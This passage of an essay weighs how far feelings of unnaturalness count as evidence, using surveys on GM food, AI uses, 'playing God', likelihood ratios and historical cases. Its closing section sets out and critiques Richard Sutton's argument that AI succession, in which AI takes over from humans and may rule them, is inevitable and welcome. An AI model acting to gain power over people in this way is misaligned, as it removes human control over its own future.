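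The absolutists also reported more disgust. Participants imagined someone eating modified tomatoes, apples, tuna or milk, and rated their disgust from 1 to 9. Absolutists averaged 5.48, other opponents 4.42 and supporters 2.62. The gap between the two groups of opponents is about half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually consider medium-sized. Absolutists also scored somewhat higher on a general test of how easily people feel disgust. Scott et al. also asked about fishing that kills dolphins. Even more people opposed that absolutely, but anger distinguished those absolutists from other opponents. Disgust therefore doesn't seem to accompany every strong moral objection.

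Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, object to asking people whether something should be illegal however great its benefits. They point out that people will say yes about child prostitution, although they oppose it because it harms children. People who think that genetically modified food causes cancer may be equally unable to imagine that it could be harmless.

Gray and Schein also reanalysed the data and found that people who thought the food was riskier wanted much tighter legal restrictions, while disgust made little difference once risk and anger were taken into account. Among the absolutists, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived risk went with a rise of 0.56 in support for restrictions, compared with 0.08 for disgust. The figure for risk among other opponents was 0.41, so the absolutists, who claimed to ignore consequences, seemed to care about them at least as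 much as other opponents did.

This doesn't settle the matter, because opposition may lead people to perceive more risk. Scott et al. note that people who already dislike modified food may come to believe bad things about it. Gray and Schein also accept that, among opponents, disgust best predicts who will claim to be an absolutist.

*Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* reports five studies in which most apparent absolutists either misunderstood the question used to identify them or could not give a valid answer. Clarifying the question and screening out people who couldn't answer it reduced the number of absolutists almost to zero. When the researchers helped opponents imagine a world in which modified food was safe and useful, most were willing to welcome it in that world.

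Later surveys have also found people who say that consequences don't matter to them. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) reports a survey of 1,599 people in three countries. Such people made up 81 per cent of opponents in the United States, 87 per cent in Germany and 93 per cent in France. They were less willing than other opponents to eat the food and more willing to campaign against it. *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism* (Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof, 2023) reports another German survey, of 636 people. Opponents were more absolutist than supporters, and would donate more to keep the technology out than supporters would to bring it in. So people who give this answer do have strong commitments. But they can be wrong about what would change their minds, and the evidence from the imagined safe world suggests that many of them are.

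Psychologists also disagree about whether the feeling is disgust. In *What lies beneath?*, Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017) measured disgust by physical reactions such as gagging and found almost no connection with attitudes to modified food. A tendency to feel "creeped out" by strange events did predict opposition. Researchers who consider the feeling disgust replied that gagging is not essential to disgust as psychologists now understand it. In *Measurement is the core disgust problem*, Cusimano, Royzman and colleagues (2018) answered that most psychologists do treat nausea as the defining feature of disgust, and presented further evidence that thinking about modified food mainly makes people feel worried and suspicious.

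Leon Kass argues that revulsion can express a wisdom we can't put into words. If the feeling is closer to suspicion, it is a reaction to a possible threat, and people can investigate whether the threat is real.

People also seldom volunteer an objection based on naturalness alone. *Genetically engineered heat-resistant coral* reports a survey about engineering coral to survive warmer seas. Only about 7 per cent of people objected in their comments to interfering with nature, but such comments were the strongest sign that a person would not support the project. Some of these objections were calls for caution, such as one person's complaint that past interference had often created new problems. Others may not have been, such as the comment "We should just leave nature as it is".

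### Playing God

Accusing scientists of "playing God" overlaps with calling their work unnatural, but Waytz and Young (2019), in *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science*, found in a pilot study that people can make either judgment without the other. People thought that a driver whose car emits carbon monoxide was tampering with nature but not playing God, and that airline bosses who conspired to fix prices were playing God but not tampering with nature.

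In one study, 82 people rated how far each of 19 scientific procedures, such as human cloning, involved playing God. A separate group of 82 rated how morally acceptable the procedures were, so nobody could adjust one rating to fit the other. Procedures rated higher on playing God tended to be rated less acceptable, with a correlation of −0.50, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. In a second study by the same researchers, 365 people gave both ratings. The correlation was −0.45 for genetically modified organisms and −0.43 for childhood vaccines, but only −0.25 for military drones.

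Waytz and Young then measured how much each person disliked playing God in general. People who disliked it more wanted less public money to go to the National Science Foundation, and their religious beliefs did not explain this. The connection was weaker when people gave away real money. In one study, 306 people divided 30 cents between two charities that fight vitamin A deficiency, one of which develops genetically modified rice. The researchers told them that the rice was the better solution and that Nobel laureates endorsed it. People who disliked playing God more still gave slightly less to the rice charity.

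Novelty contributes to whether people find something unnatural. Waytz and Young described two medical procedures to 494 people, an established one with known risks and a new one that reduced those risks. People thought the new procedure involved more playing God and rated it less acceptable (5.08 against 5.26 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small and may reflect a sensible doubt about whether new procedures are as safe as their inventors promise.

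In a larger study, 903 people read either about the medical procedures or about an old and a new way of sentencing drug offenders. Participants again found the new procedure less acceptable than the old one, but they found the new way of sentencing more acceptable than the old (4.96 against 4.70). A general bias towards the status quo would have made both the new procedure and the new way of sentencing less acceptable.

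In the last study, Waytz and Young randomly assigned people to write about either a time when they or someone they knew had played God or a time they had made a meal. Examples of playing God included giving birth to a daughter and running a small business. People who had written about playing God then rated the 19 scientific procedures as slightly more acceptable, at about 4.05 against 3.82. The random assignment supports the idea that the reminder caused the difference. But the researchers left out anyone who couldn't think of an example, and those people may have been the most uncomfortable with the idea of playing God. The researchers checked whether the resulting imbalance between the groups explained the result and concluded that it did not.

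### The background to our choices

A theory from the British philosopher Richard Norman would explain why people object to new ways of altering cells but not to new ways of sentencing offenders. Norman argued in 1996 that we can make significant choices only against a background of conditions that we don't regard as open to choice. *The Supposed Sin of Defying Nature* (Blackford, 2005) lists such conditions, including sex, having and raising children, ageing, death, the need to work, and the existence of illness and pain. For example, a woman deciding whether to have a child in her thirties has a hard choice partly because she can't postpone it for ever. If technology let her have children at any age, she would have more freedom, but the choice would no longer mean the same thing.

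On this theory, people call a technology "against nature" when it threatens one of these background conditions. Changing how human cells work might do so, but changing sentencing laws doesn't, because everybody knows that people wrote them.

The theory explains the reaction without justifying it. *Sinning against nature* argues that appeals to nature can be more psychologically attractive than their merits as arguments warrant. Norman himself defended IVF and denied that his idea gave a valid objection to using ovarian tissue for assisted conception. According to the first part of Blackford's column, the bioethicist Stephen Holland took the idea further and argued that it does reveal something morally problematic about reproductive technologies. Anyone who follows Holland has to show that people could not adjust to a new background. People did adjust when contraception separated sex from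 having children, and those who use it still make serious choices about both.

### A hundred uses of AI

If the theory is right, the uses of a new technology that seem most unnatural should be those that affect love, birth and death. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) examines the broader question of what makes the public accept or reject a use of AI, but its ratings allow a rough check of this prediction.

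Eriksson and colleagues surveyed 589 people who matched the American population in sex, age and political affiliation. They listed 50 personal and 50 organisational uses of AI, including ways of treating AI systems themselves. Each participant saw 12 uses from one half of the list, so about 70 people rated each use. For each use, participants first reported their experience of it, then ticked any of five qualities that applied: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. Finally, they rated how acceptable it was, from 1 to 7. The researchers had chosen these five qualities from twelve candidates because they best predicted acceptability in a pilot survey of 120 people.

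| Use of AI | Called it unnatural | Acceptability (1–7) | Experience (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance with an AI robot | 97% | 1.89 | 1.05 |
| AI version of yourself for after your death | 92% | 2.42 | 1.20 |
| Romance with an AI by voice or text | 91% | 2.11 | 1.14 |
| Robot that delivers a baby | 75% | 1.75 | 1.20 |
| AI that decides whether to launch nuclear bombs | 62% | 1.31 | 1.25 |
| AI that decides how you vote | 41% | 2.11 | 1.21 |
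| Car with no human on board | 28% | 3.43 | 1.34 |
| AI that manages your finances | 7% | 4.25 | 1.65 |

These ratings fit the theory fairly well. People had about as little experience of letting AI choose their vote as of making an AI version of themselves, but they called making the AI version unnatural more than twice as often, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the ratings. Some ratings don't fit the theory, though. For example, 87 per cent said it would be unnatural to make a pet more intelligent by merging it with AI, although the intelligence of pets is hardly a condition of human choice.

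Most people would presumably call Vera's relationship with Theodore unnatural, since 91 per cent said romance with a chatbot was. But people don't find everything they call unnatural unacceptable. Nearly half said it was unnatural to apologise to an AI system after giving it confusing instructions, yet the average acceptability rating for doing so was 5.25. Similarly, 58 per cent said it was unnatural to rely on AI for emotional support in a crisis, but the average rating was slightly on the acceptable side, at 4.25.

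### How much unnaturalness adds

Eriksson and colleagues used a formula to predict the average acceptability of each use of AI from the percentages of people who ticked each quality. They left out one use at a time, fitted the formula to the other 99, and checked its prediction for the omitted use. The predictions explained 91.4 per cent of the variance in acceptability. With only risk and benefit in the formula, the figure fell to 69.6 per cent. People's moral judgments of AI therefore involve more than the risks and benefits they see. Individuals are much harder to predict than these group averages, because differences between the uses accounted for only 36.7 per cent of the variance in individual ratings.

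The researchers also fitted separate formulas for different kinds of use. The number attached to unnaturalness was −1.59 for personal uses, −2.62 for organisational uses and −2.74 for ways of treating AI systems. It gives the predicted change in acceptability if the share of people who call something unnatural rose from none to all, while the other four qualities stayed the same. The last figure rests on only 20 items. For a romance with a robot, the formula for personal uses gives:

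3.90 − 1.04(0.42) + 2.72(0.11) − 1.16(0.26) − 1.59(0.97) − 0.11(0.12) = 1.91

The numbers in brackets are the shares of people who called the romance risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural, and a threat to accountability. The actual average was 1.89. If nobody had called it unnatural, the formula would predict 3.45, still just below the neutral point of 4.

Two of the survey's items also allow a comparison between therapy and enhancement. Merging with AI to regain physical abilities lost through injury or illness scored 4.36, while merging with AI to enhance one's cognitive abilities scored 2.70. The same formula gives each quality's contribution to the predicted gap.

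| Quality | Regaining physical abilities | Enhancing cognitive abilities | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits someone | 63% | 28% | 0.95 |
| Unnatural | 44% | 64% | 0.32 |
| Risky | 38% | 57% | 0.20 |
| Dishonest | 5% | 17% | 0.14 |
| Reduces accountability | 8% | 19% | 0.01 |
| Total | | | 1.62 |

Unnaturalness accounts for about a fifth of the gap, and the belief that enhancement benefits fewer people accounts for more than half. The comparison is imperfect because one item is about the body and the other about the mind. Still, it suggests that people who object to cognitive enhancement may do so more because they doubt it would benefit anyone than because they find it unnatural.

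Unnaturalness and benefit are hard to separate completely. Across the 100 uses, the correlation between them was −0.62, the strongest between any two of the five qualities. Perhaps people overlook the benefits of things that seem unnatural to them, or perhaps they are quicker to call something unnatural when they can't see the point of it.

Participants may also tick "unnatural" simply to express disapproval, in which case the formula would be predicting disapproval from disapproval. To test this, Eriksson and colleagues separated people who found a use acceptable from those who found it unacceptable. They calculated how often each group ticked each quality and averaged the two figures, so that a use couldn't score as more unnatural just because more people disliked it. With these scores, the five qualities explained 46.6 per cent of the variance, about half as much as before.

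That check may be too strict. If some people reject a use because it seems unnatural, giving both groups equal weight removes part of a real effect. The two groups also agreed fairly well about which uses were unnatural (a correlation of 0.55), but much less about which were beneficial (0.20). So "unnatural" seems to describe something that people on both sides can recognise, but the 91.4 per cent probably overstates how much the five qualities explain.

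### Experience

People with experience of a particular use of AI were less likely to call it unnatural, risky or dishonest, and more likely to see a benefit in it. They also found it more acceptable, with a typical correlation between experience and acceptability of 0.34 for personal uses and 0.21 for organisational ones. Eriksson and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which people adopt the uses they find acceptable and then accept them more as they get used to them.

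A cross-sectional survey, which questions each person only once, can't show that using chatbots makes them seem less unnatural. The people who try them may be those who never thought them unnatural. The correlation for organisational uses is better evidence that familiarity matters, because customers don't usually choose whether a company's AI answers them. But people who dislike AI may still avoid such companies, or have forgotten that they dealt with one. Eriksson and colleagues calculated that the five qualities accounted for 43.9 per cent of the link between experience and acceptability, but the calculation assumes that experience shapes attitudes, not the reverse.

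The same difficulty affects the main result, since people may decide that a use is unacceptable and then look for qualities that justify the decision. The survey also covered only Americans and was done once, so it can't show whether someone who calls a romance with a robot unnatural today will still do so in ten years. If the feeling fades as people get used to something that hasn't changed, it is weaker evidence that anything was wrong.

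To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people over time. Lab Manager's *Understanding the Science Behind Genetically Modified Foods* describes a study that followed 231 American undergraduates for five weeks as they learned the basic science behind genetically modified food. They became more positive about it, more willing to eat it and less inclined to think it risky. But they were learning about a technology, not living with it. Researchers doing a similar study of AI companions would need to question people before they began such a relationship and again afterwards, when some might feel as Vera does.

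## How much evidence a feeling of unnaturalness gives

The strength of a feeling of unnaturalness as evidence of harm depends on how much more often the feeling arises for harmful changes than for harmless ones. Even a strong and widespread feeling can be weak evidence, just as a smoke alarm is weak evidence of fire if it goes off whenever somebody makes toast. Surveys show which things people call unnatural, but not whether those things turn out badly.

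### The likelihood ratio

Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors propose 1,000 new treatments and 200 of them would do more harm than good, so that any given treatment has a 20 per cent chance of being harmful. A woman feels that a treatment is unnatural in 80 per cent of the harmful cases and 60 per cent of the harmless ones, which makes 160 harmful treatments and 480 harmless ones. If a treatment feels unnatural to her, the chance that it is harmful is therefore 160 in 640, or 25 per cent, only slightly higher than before. If she had the feeling about only 20 per cent of the harmless treatments, the chance would be 50 per cent.

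| How often she has the feeling | Harmful treatments that cause it | Harmless treatments that cause it | Chance of harm if she has it | Chance of harm if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of harmful, 60% of harmless | 160 | 480 | 25% | 11% |
| 80% of harmful, 20% of harmless | 160 | 160 | 50% | 6% |

The likelihood ratio is how much more often a sign appears when a claim is true than when it is false. Arbital's *Likelihood ratio* gives the example of a murder in which Professor Plum would have used a knife 25 per cent of the time and Mrs White only 5 per cent. A knife wound therefore multiplies by five the odds that the killer was Plum rather than White. Here the ratio is 80/60, or about 1.3, in the first row and 4 in the second. The odds of harm were 1 to 4, so the first feeling makes them 1 to 3 and the second makes them even.

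Statisticians use "likelihood" for how strongly a hypothesis predicts the evidence, which is easily confused with how probable the evidence makes the hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* calls the term unfortunate. If 80 per cent of harmful treatments feel unnatural, it does not follow that 80 per cent of the treatments that feel unnatural are harmful. Somebody who remembers having a bad feeling about most of the things that went wrong knows only the first percentage, which is the same in both rows of the table. To estimate the second, she also needs to remember the bad feelings about things that turned out fine, which are much easier to forget.

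Even the weaker feeling could change a close decision. Suppose a treatment does 30 units of good if it is harmless and 100 units of harm if it isn't. If the feeling raises the chance of harm from 20 to 25 per cent, the average benefit falls from 24 − 20 = 4 units to 22.5 − 25 = −2.5 units, and the treatment is no longer worth giving.

The feeling matters much less once there are trials. If a treatment has a 20 per cent chance of being harmful, and a trial gives a bad result for 90 per cent of harmful treatments and 10 per cent of harmless ones, a good result cuts the chance of harm to 2.7 per cent. The weaker feeling, if it is independent of the trial, then raises that chance only to 3.6 per cent.

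### Counting a risk twice

That calculation depends on the evidence being independent. Suppose that the woman in the second row of the table has the feeling exactly when a treatment is new, and that 80 per cent of harmful treatments are new but only 20 per cent of harmless ones are. Learning that a treatment is new raises the chance of harm from 20 to 50 per cent. Learning that she also finds it unnatural changes nothing, because she finds every new treatment unnatural. A doctor who treated the novelty and the feeling as separate warnings would multiply the odds by four twice and wrongly put the chance of harm at 80 per cent.

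Psychologists have found that people tend to think an outcome is more likely the more they dislike it, a tendency called the affect heuristic. Roache and Clarke, in *Bioconservatism, Bioliberalism, and Repugnance*, suspect that this influences judgments about enhancement. People also judge an event to be likelier if they can easily think of an example. Roache and Clarke point out that Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* comes to mind very easily. A Google search for the title in June 2007 returned about 21 million results, while hardly anyone had heard of more hopeful visions of an enhanced society. If a million people feel uneasy about enhancement because of Huxley, their unease all comes from one novelist's guess in 1932 and shouldn't be counted as a million independent pieces of evidence.

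The feeling adds evidence when it draws on information that we haven't already counted. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say why, and a sensible doctor will check. Traditions can store this kind of information too. Cooks in Mexico and Central America have long treated maize with lime or ash, which makes its niacin available to the body. Poor Europeans who lived largely on untreated maize often developed pellagra, a disease caused by a lack of niacin. A cook who felt that untreated maize was wrong would have been right, even without knowing about niacin.

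In both examples the feeling came from experience of many cases with known results. *Reasons reflection and repugnance* argues that wise people rely on an intuition over reflective thought only if reflection, training and experience have shaped it. Almost nobody has that kind of experience with enhancement. A nurse has watched hundreds of patients recover or die, but no one has watched what happens to people who have gene therapy for intelligence.

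Roache and Clarke offer some clues that an intuition may be misleading. For example, it may conflict with the person's more basic beliefs, be hard to put into words, or concern something outside everyday life. They think all of these apply to intuitions about enhancement. But being hard to put into words is a poor clue, because we should expect the same of intuitions based on stored experience. Unfamiliarity is a better clue, because the person then has no stored experience to draw on.

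Someone's unease may still reflect a different kind of experience, such as experience with the people promoting a technology. A patient who has tried several supposed miracle cures may have learned to recognise a salesman. The patient's unease is then useful evidence about the salesman, and we should ask whether independent doctors make the same claims he does.

### The track record

In principle, we could estimate the likelihood ratio from history, but the easiest mistake is to choose the cases after deciding what they should show. A defender of enhancement will list vaccination, anaesthesia in childbirth and IVF, and a bioconservative will list trans fats and antibiotics in farming. Each case is also more complicated than the people who cite it suggest.

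The English doctor Edward Jenner announced in 1798 that infecting people with cowpox, a mild disease of cattle, protected them against smallpox. One of his opponents, the respected physician Benjamin Moseley, held in *Treatise on the Lues Bovilla* (1805) that "experience is not necessary" to know that cowpox could not prevent smallpox, and feared the effects of putting "a bestial humour into the human frame". Boddice (2015) quotes him asking what might happen "after a long lapse of years". Moseley was not cautious about the older practice of inoculating people with smallpox itself. Two physicians had told a parliamentary committee that it killed about one patient in 300. Moseley answered that in skilled hands it need not kill one in 300,000, and that matter from a corpse worked as well as matter from a living patient. Neither method was natural, but he was used to smallpox inoculation. He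 may also have made money from it, according to an accusation that LSHTM's *The Historical Collection* (2024) reports.

Vaccination later eradicated smallpox. A modelling study, *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health*, estimates that vaccines against 14 other pathogens have prevented 154 million deaths since 1974. Still, Moseley was right that some vaccinated people later caught smallpox, because the protection faded. Nineteenth-century doctors who passed the vaccine from one person's arm to another's also sometimes passed on syphilis. But this was ordinary human syphilis, which Moseley's horror of cattle did not help him foresee. He thought his own method carried no such danger.

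When the Edinburgh obstetrician James Young Simpson recommended anaesthesia for childbirth in 1847, nearly every leading obstetrician in Western Europe and the United States objected. According to *John Snow's Practice of Obstetric Anesthesia*, many of them called childbirth a "natural" process and anaesthesia "meddling". They also thought it was dangerous, and they had some reason to. Simpson's first paper described only six patients. He poured the drug onto a cloth over the patient's face, paid little attention to the dose, and kept her unresponsive until after the birth.

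John Snow, a London doctor, was more careful. He gave chloroform to 77 women in labour, waiting until labour was well advanced and using doses small enough that many of the women could still push when asked. Francis Ramsbotham, the author of a popular textbook, had opposed anaesthesia but changed his mind when the casualties proved "astonishingly few". Within ten years medical opposition had faded, although anaesthesia in childbirth was no more natural than before. This suggests that many doctors had mostly meant "unsafe" when they said "unnatural", so treating the two as separate objections in 1847 would have meant counting one objection twice.

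Historians disagree about how much opposition came from the churches in this dispute, though the usual story describes it as fierce. Accounts may exaggerate past panics because foolish opponents make a good story.

Critics accused scientists working on in vitro fertilization (IVF) of playing God as soon as the first results from animal experiments appeared in the 1930s, according to *Use of in vitro fertilization*. When Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in 1978, Gallup asked 2,684 Americans whether they opposed the procedure because it was "not natural" or favoured it because it helped couples to have children. Twenty-eight per cent opposed it and 60 per cent favoured it (Kiefer 2003, *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization*). The question supplied the reason, so we can't tell how many of the 28 per cent would have mentioned nature themselves. Doctors at the time were also unsure whether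 the baby would be normal.

At least 12 million births have since resulted from assisted reproduction, according to *Investigating the Association of Assisted Reproduction Techniques and Adverse Perinatal Outcomes*. It has done some harm, mainly by making twins and larger multiple births more common. These pregnancies carry a six-fold higher risk of prematurity and serious complications, though doctors can reduce this risk by transferring one embryo at a time. Multiple pregnancies also happen naturally, so a suspicion of the artificial would not have led anyone to expect this harm.

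In May 2024, 82 per cent of Americans called IVF morally acceptable, according to Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos*. Opinion about cloning has hardly changed. Gallup found that 88 per cent thought human cloning morally wrong in 2001 and 86 per cent in May 2026. We can't check that judgement against the lives of cloned children, because there are none. More surprisingly, 63 per cent thought cloning animals wrong in 2001 and 64 per cent in 2026, even though scientists have been doing it since the 1990s. Perhaps time changes opinion only if people know someone who has benefited.

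**Trans fats.** Manufacturers make liquid vegetable oil solid by treating it with hydrogen, which produces trans fats if they stop partway. Scrinis (2014), in *Nutritionism. Hydrogenation. Margarine, butter, and the trans-fats fiasco*, describes how many nutrition experts recommended margarine over butter from the 1960s, though they knew little about trans fats. The Canadian biochemist Ross Hume Hall objected in 1974 that the product was "completely unnatural". In 1986 the nutritionist Joan Gussow said, "I trust cows more than chemists". In 1990 a Dutch study found that trans fats were worse for blood cholesterol than the saturated fats in butter. The World Health Organization now attributes more than 278,000 deaths a year to industrial trans fat.

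This is the best case for the feeling, because it was right when many experts were wrong. *Palm oil and health* adds that American campaigners had pressed manufacturers to replace palm oil with hydrogenated oils, and later turned against the trans fats that resulted. But Hall also cited studies in which hydrogenated oils seemed to raise cholesterol, so he did not rely on the feeling alone. Cows make trans fats too, and WHO considers these "equally harmful". The trans fats from cows did less damage because they make up only about 2 to 5 per cent of the fat in milk and beef, while margarines of the 1970s and 1980s usually contained 15 to 25 per cent. The dairy industry also had its own reasons to encourage suspicion of margarine, which some American states once required manufacturers to colour pink.

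In the 1950s farmers began adding small doses of antibiotics to animal feed to make healthy animals grow faster. Small doses kill the most vulnerable bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply, and some of these have spread to people. The European Union banned the practice in 2006. Someone appealing to nature could have objected to drugging healthy animals, but could equally have defended it, because many antibiotics come from moulds and soil bacteria. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, gave a far more useful warning in 1945, when he said that doses too small to kill microbes could make them resistant.

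In four of these five cases, somebody at the time called the technology unnatural, and one of those four technologies did great harm overall. Adding one more case could change that fraction a good deal, so it isn't a measurement. We would also need to know about changes that nobody thought unnatural. Tobacco and asbestos come from nature, and both kept killing people long after they had become familiar. Most harmless inventions, such as the paper clip, alarmed nobody and appear in no history of technological panics. The list also leaves out technologies that people abandoned because they seemed unnatural, some of which might have been terrible.

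A fair study would begin with a list made for another purpose, such as every food additive regulators approved in a particular decade. People who didn't know how the additives had turned out would rate how unnatural they seemed, using descriptions from the time. A separate group would assess how much harm each additive did. Without such a study, the history does not justify a likelihood ratio far from 1 in either direction.

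### Debunking the feeling

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief deserves less trust because its cause would have produced it whether or not it was true. In the language of likelihood ratios, this means that the ratio is 1. For the feeling of unnaturalness, the argument runs:

- Causal premise: people have the feeling because a thing is new or disgusts them.
- Epistemic premise: being new or disgusting does not make a thing more likely to be harmful or wrong.
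- Conclusion: the feeling is not evidence that the thing is harmful or wrong.

The argument cannot show that the thing is harmless, because if it succeeds, we return to our original estimate of the chance of harm, which may be high.

Psychologists disagree about whether the feeling of unnaturalness is disgust. Novelty can't fully explain the feeling either, because it puts people off medical procedures but not sentencing laws. May (2016), in *Repugnance as Performance Error*, goes further and argues that disgust is psychologically irrelevant to moral judgments about what seems unnatural. If he is right, Leon Kass is wrong to treat revulsion as a guide, and critics who explain his views as mere revulsion are wrong too.

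The epistemic premise is false about harm, because new things are riskier than things with a long record of safe use. But even without the feeling, we can see that a treatment is new, so a feeling that responds only to newness gives us no further evidence.

Another reply is that the argument would discredit all our moral intuitions, since they all have causes and evolution is probably among them. The philosopher Peter Singer accepts this. He argues that moral intuitions evolved to suit small groups of people, so we should not treat them as data at all. Roache and Clarke think this goes too far, and doubt that we could form any moral beliefs without relying on intuition somewhere. They cite a thought experiment by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which you wake up to find that music lovers have kidnapped you and connected your kidneys to an unconscious violinist, who will die unless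 you stay connected for nine months. Most people feel that you have no duty to stay, and Thomson uses this to argue that a right to life does not automatically include a right to use another person's body. Someone who rejected every intuition would have to reject the one about the violinist, along with the intuition that suffering is bad.

The reply works against Singer, but someone could make a more selective debunking argument, that this particular feeling changes when only familiarity changes. Moseley, for example, feared the newer and safer of the two kinds of inoculation. Roache and Clarke give another example, the feeling that incest is wrong. It probably helps to prevent inbreeding, but people still have it about consenting adults who cannot conceive. The danger the feeling evolved to prevent is absent in that case, so we need some other reason to trust it.

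Even a selective debunking argument needs moral assumptions, because we can't say that a feeling responds to something irrelevant without a view about what is relevant. For example, a debunker who dismisses an attachment to familiar things as bias assumes that familiarity has no value of its own, which a follower of G. A. Cohen might deny. Lillehammer argues in *The Epistemology of Ethical Intuitions* that the challenge to our intuitions based on their causes is exaggerated, and that it is partly about ethics as well as knowledge.

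Most philosophers therefore weigh intuitions against one another and against their other beliefs, and revise whichever fit worst. John Rawls called this method reflective equilibrium. *Moral Intuition* notes that these intuitions include ones about general principles, such as the principle that two actions cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way. Someone who holds that principle and accepts one treatment but rejects another has to find a difference between them that matters. The conservative writer Yuval Levin, whom Roache and Clarke quote, sees a drawback in this approach, because a taboo that people have to defend like any other opinion loses the reverence that gave it authority. But he concludes that conservatives in a democracy have no alternative to defending taboos this way.

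### Harm and wrongness

People can usually find out eventually whether a treatment was harmful. But some take a feeling of unnaturalness as a sign that a treatment is *wrong*, whatever its consequences. Most Americans now accept IVF, but they are divided over destroying the leftover frozen embryos. 49 per cent think it is morally acceptable and 43 per cent think it is wrong, and the two groups could disagree about this even if they agreed about every medical result.

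We can't draw up a table of likelihoods for wrongness as we did for harm, because we would have to use our moral judgments to list which treatments are wrong. It is also unclear what the numbers would mean. We can easily imagine that a dangerous drug had been safe, but if cruelty is wrong, it is hard to imagine a world just like ours in which cruelty is fine, so it is unclear how often people would object to it there. The same puzzle arises in mathematics, where a false conjecture could not have been true, and yet an expert's hunch about a conjecture is still evidence for someone who doesn't know the answer. But mathematicians can compare past hunches with proofs, and we can't check moral judgments that way.

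The weight a moral hunch deserves depends partly on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Some realists identify wrongness with natural facts, such as facts about suffering. If wrongness is a matter of suffering, a feeling of unnaturalness is evidence of wrongness only if it is evidence of suffering, so the question is again how much harm the act does. Other realists, called intuitionists, think moral facts are not natural facts, as Moore thought about goodness. On many versions of this view, if an act simply seems wrong to us, we have some reason to think it is, until we find a reason to distrust the impression. Intuitionists can therefore give the feeling more weight than other philosophers can, but they can also discount the kinds of intuition most open to bias.

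Debunking arguments are a particular problem for intuitionists. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that natural selection favoured values that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, so if moral facts are independent of us, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values matched them. David Enoch, a realist, answers that survival is at least somewhat good, so creatures that evolved to value what helps them survive will have values that are roughly right. This reply may support our concern about pain or about our children. It offers much less support for the feeling that a *safe* therapy is unnatural, because it gives no reason to expect a suspicion of strange things to match moral facts once the danger has gone.

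Anti-realists deny that there are independent moral facts. Some, called error theorists, think that moral claims are meant to describe such facts and never do, so no feeling could be evidence that a moral claim is true. Others think that calling a therapy wrong expresses disapproval of it. On this view, a feeling of unnaturalness can be evidence of what a person would still disapprove of after learning more and thinking it over. It may be poor evidence of that, since most opponents of modified food could welcome it once they imagined it as safe and useful.

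Suppose a woman knows that the intelligence therapy is safe, has got used to the idea, and has considered the arguments on both sides, but it still seems wrong to her. A realist will say that she could be mistaken, just as slave owners could be sincere and well informed but wrong. An anti-realist of the second kind will say that her objection reflects what she values, and that there is no further fact that she has missed. But an anti-realist who values something else can still oppose her.

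When Kass asks governments to ban cloning, he treats revulsion as wisdom that should guide people who don't share it. That is hard to defend on an anti-realist view, and realists will want a reason to think that the people who feel revulsion are right. Roache and Clarke's practical advice, which doesn't depend on metaethics, is that bioconservatives should appeal to values their opponents already hold, as people do when they invoke respect for life or equality in arguments about abortion or the relation between the sexes. Bioconservatives who refuse to do this will have little influence on the law, especially if more people use enhancements and the revulsion fades.

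## Natural order in arguments about AI

People who appeal to nature in the debate over human enhancement mostly want less change, but some who appeal to it in the debate over AI want more. They think machines cleverer than us are nature's next step and that we should welcome them. Religious critics answer that enthusiasts for AI have forgotten our place in the created order.

### Succession

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial, error and reward. He is also a prominent defender of succession, the idea that AI will take over from ordinary human beings as the most powerful thing on Earth. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton gave four reasons why succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable:

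- The world has no unified government and no consensus about how to run it.
- Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
- They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
- Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The first reason, the lack of a unified world government, is weaker than it looks. There was none when Dolly the sheep was born either, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a child in the thirty years since. AI is far more profitable than cloning, so it is harder to stop, but that makes succession likely rather than inevitable. The last reason, that the most intelligent gain power, does not hold among people, since the cleverest seldom rule. It may hold for much larger gaps in intelligence, as gorillas' dependence on human goodwill suggests.

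Sutton (2026), in *The future of AI*, a talk in Los Angeles, called AI the universe's inevitable next step, "in which case" we should embrace it with courage and pride. Even if his prediction is right, the argument is valid only with the added premise that we should embrace whatever is inevitable. But everybody will die, and hardly anyone thinks that we should be proud of it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports a conversation with an employee of a big AI lab who also thinks that superintelligence is unstoppable and expects a benevolent AI to rule over us permanently, but who said this was "not my preferred outcome".

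Sutton has other reasons for his optimism. He told Patel that the universe has gone through stages in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and living things now design intelligent machines. But we are glad that life appeared because living things can enjoy their lives, not because of its place in this sequence. If the new machines felt nothing, a universe containing only them would seem a great loss. If they had rich lives of their own, that would be a reason to welcome them, and just as good a reason if they had arisen by a fluke.

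Sutton also thinks that humanity's record is poor, so we should be open to change. Patel replied that Russians in the 1900s also had good reason to want change, but should have asked what kind before supporting the Bolsheviks. Sutton accepted that some kinds of succession would be bad, although NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* quotes him predicting an "unalloyed good". He also suggested that change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with his fourth reason, that the most intelligent beings gain power whether or not anyone else consents.

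Sutton's strongest point, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, is that it would be unethical to keep powerful AI systems as slaves. He may be right if they have interests of their own, but freeing them wouldn't require letting them rule over us.

### The will of the universe

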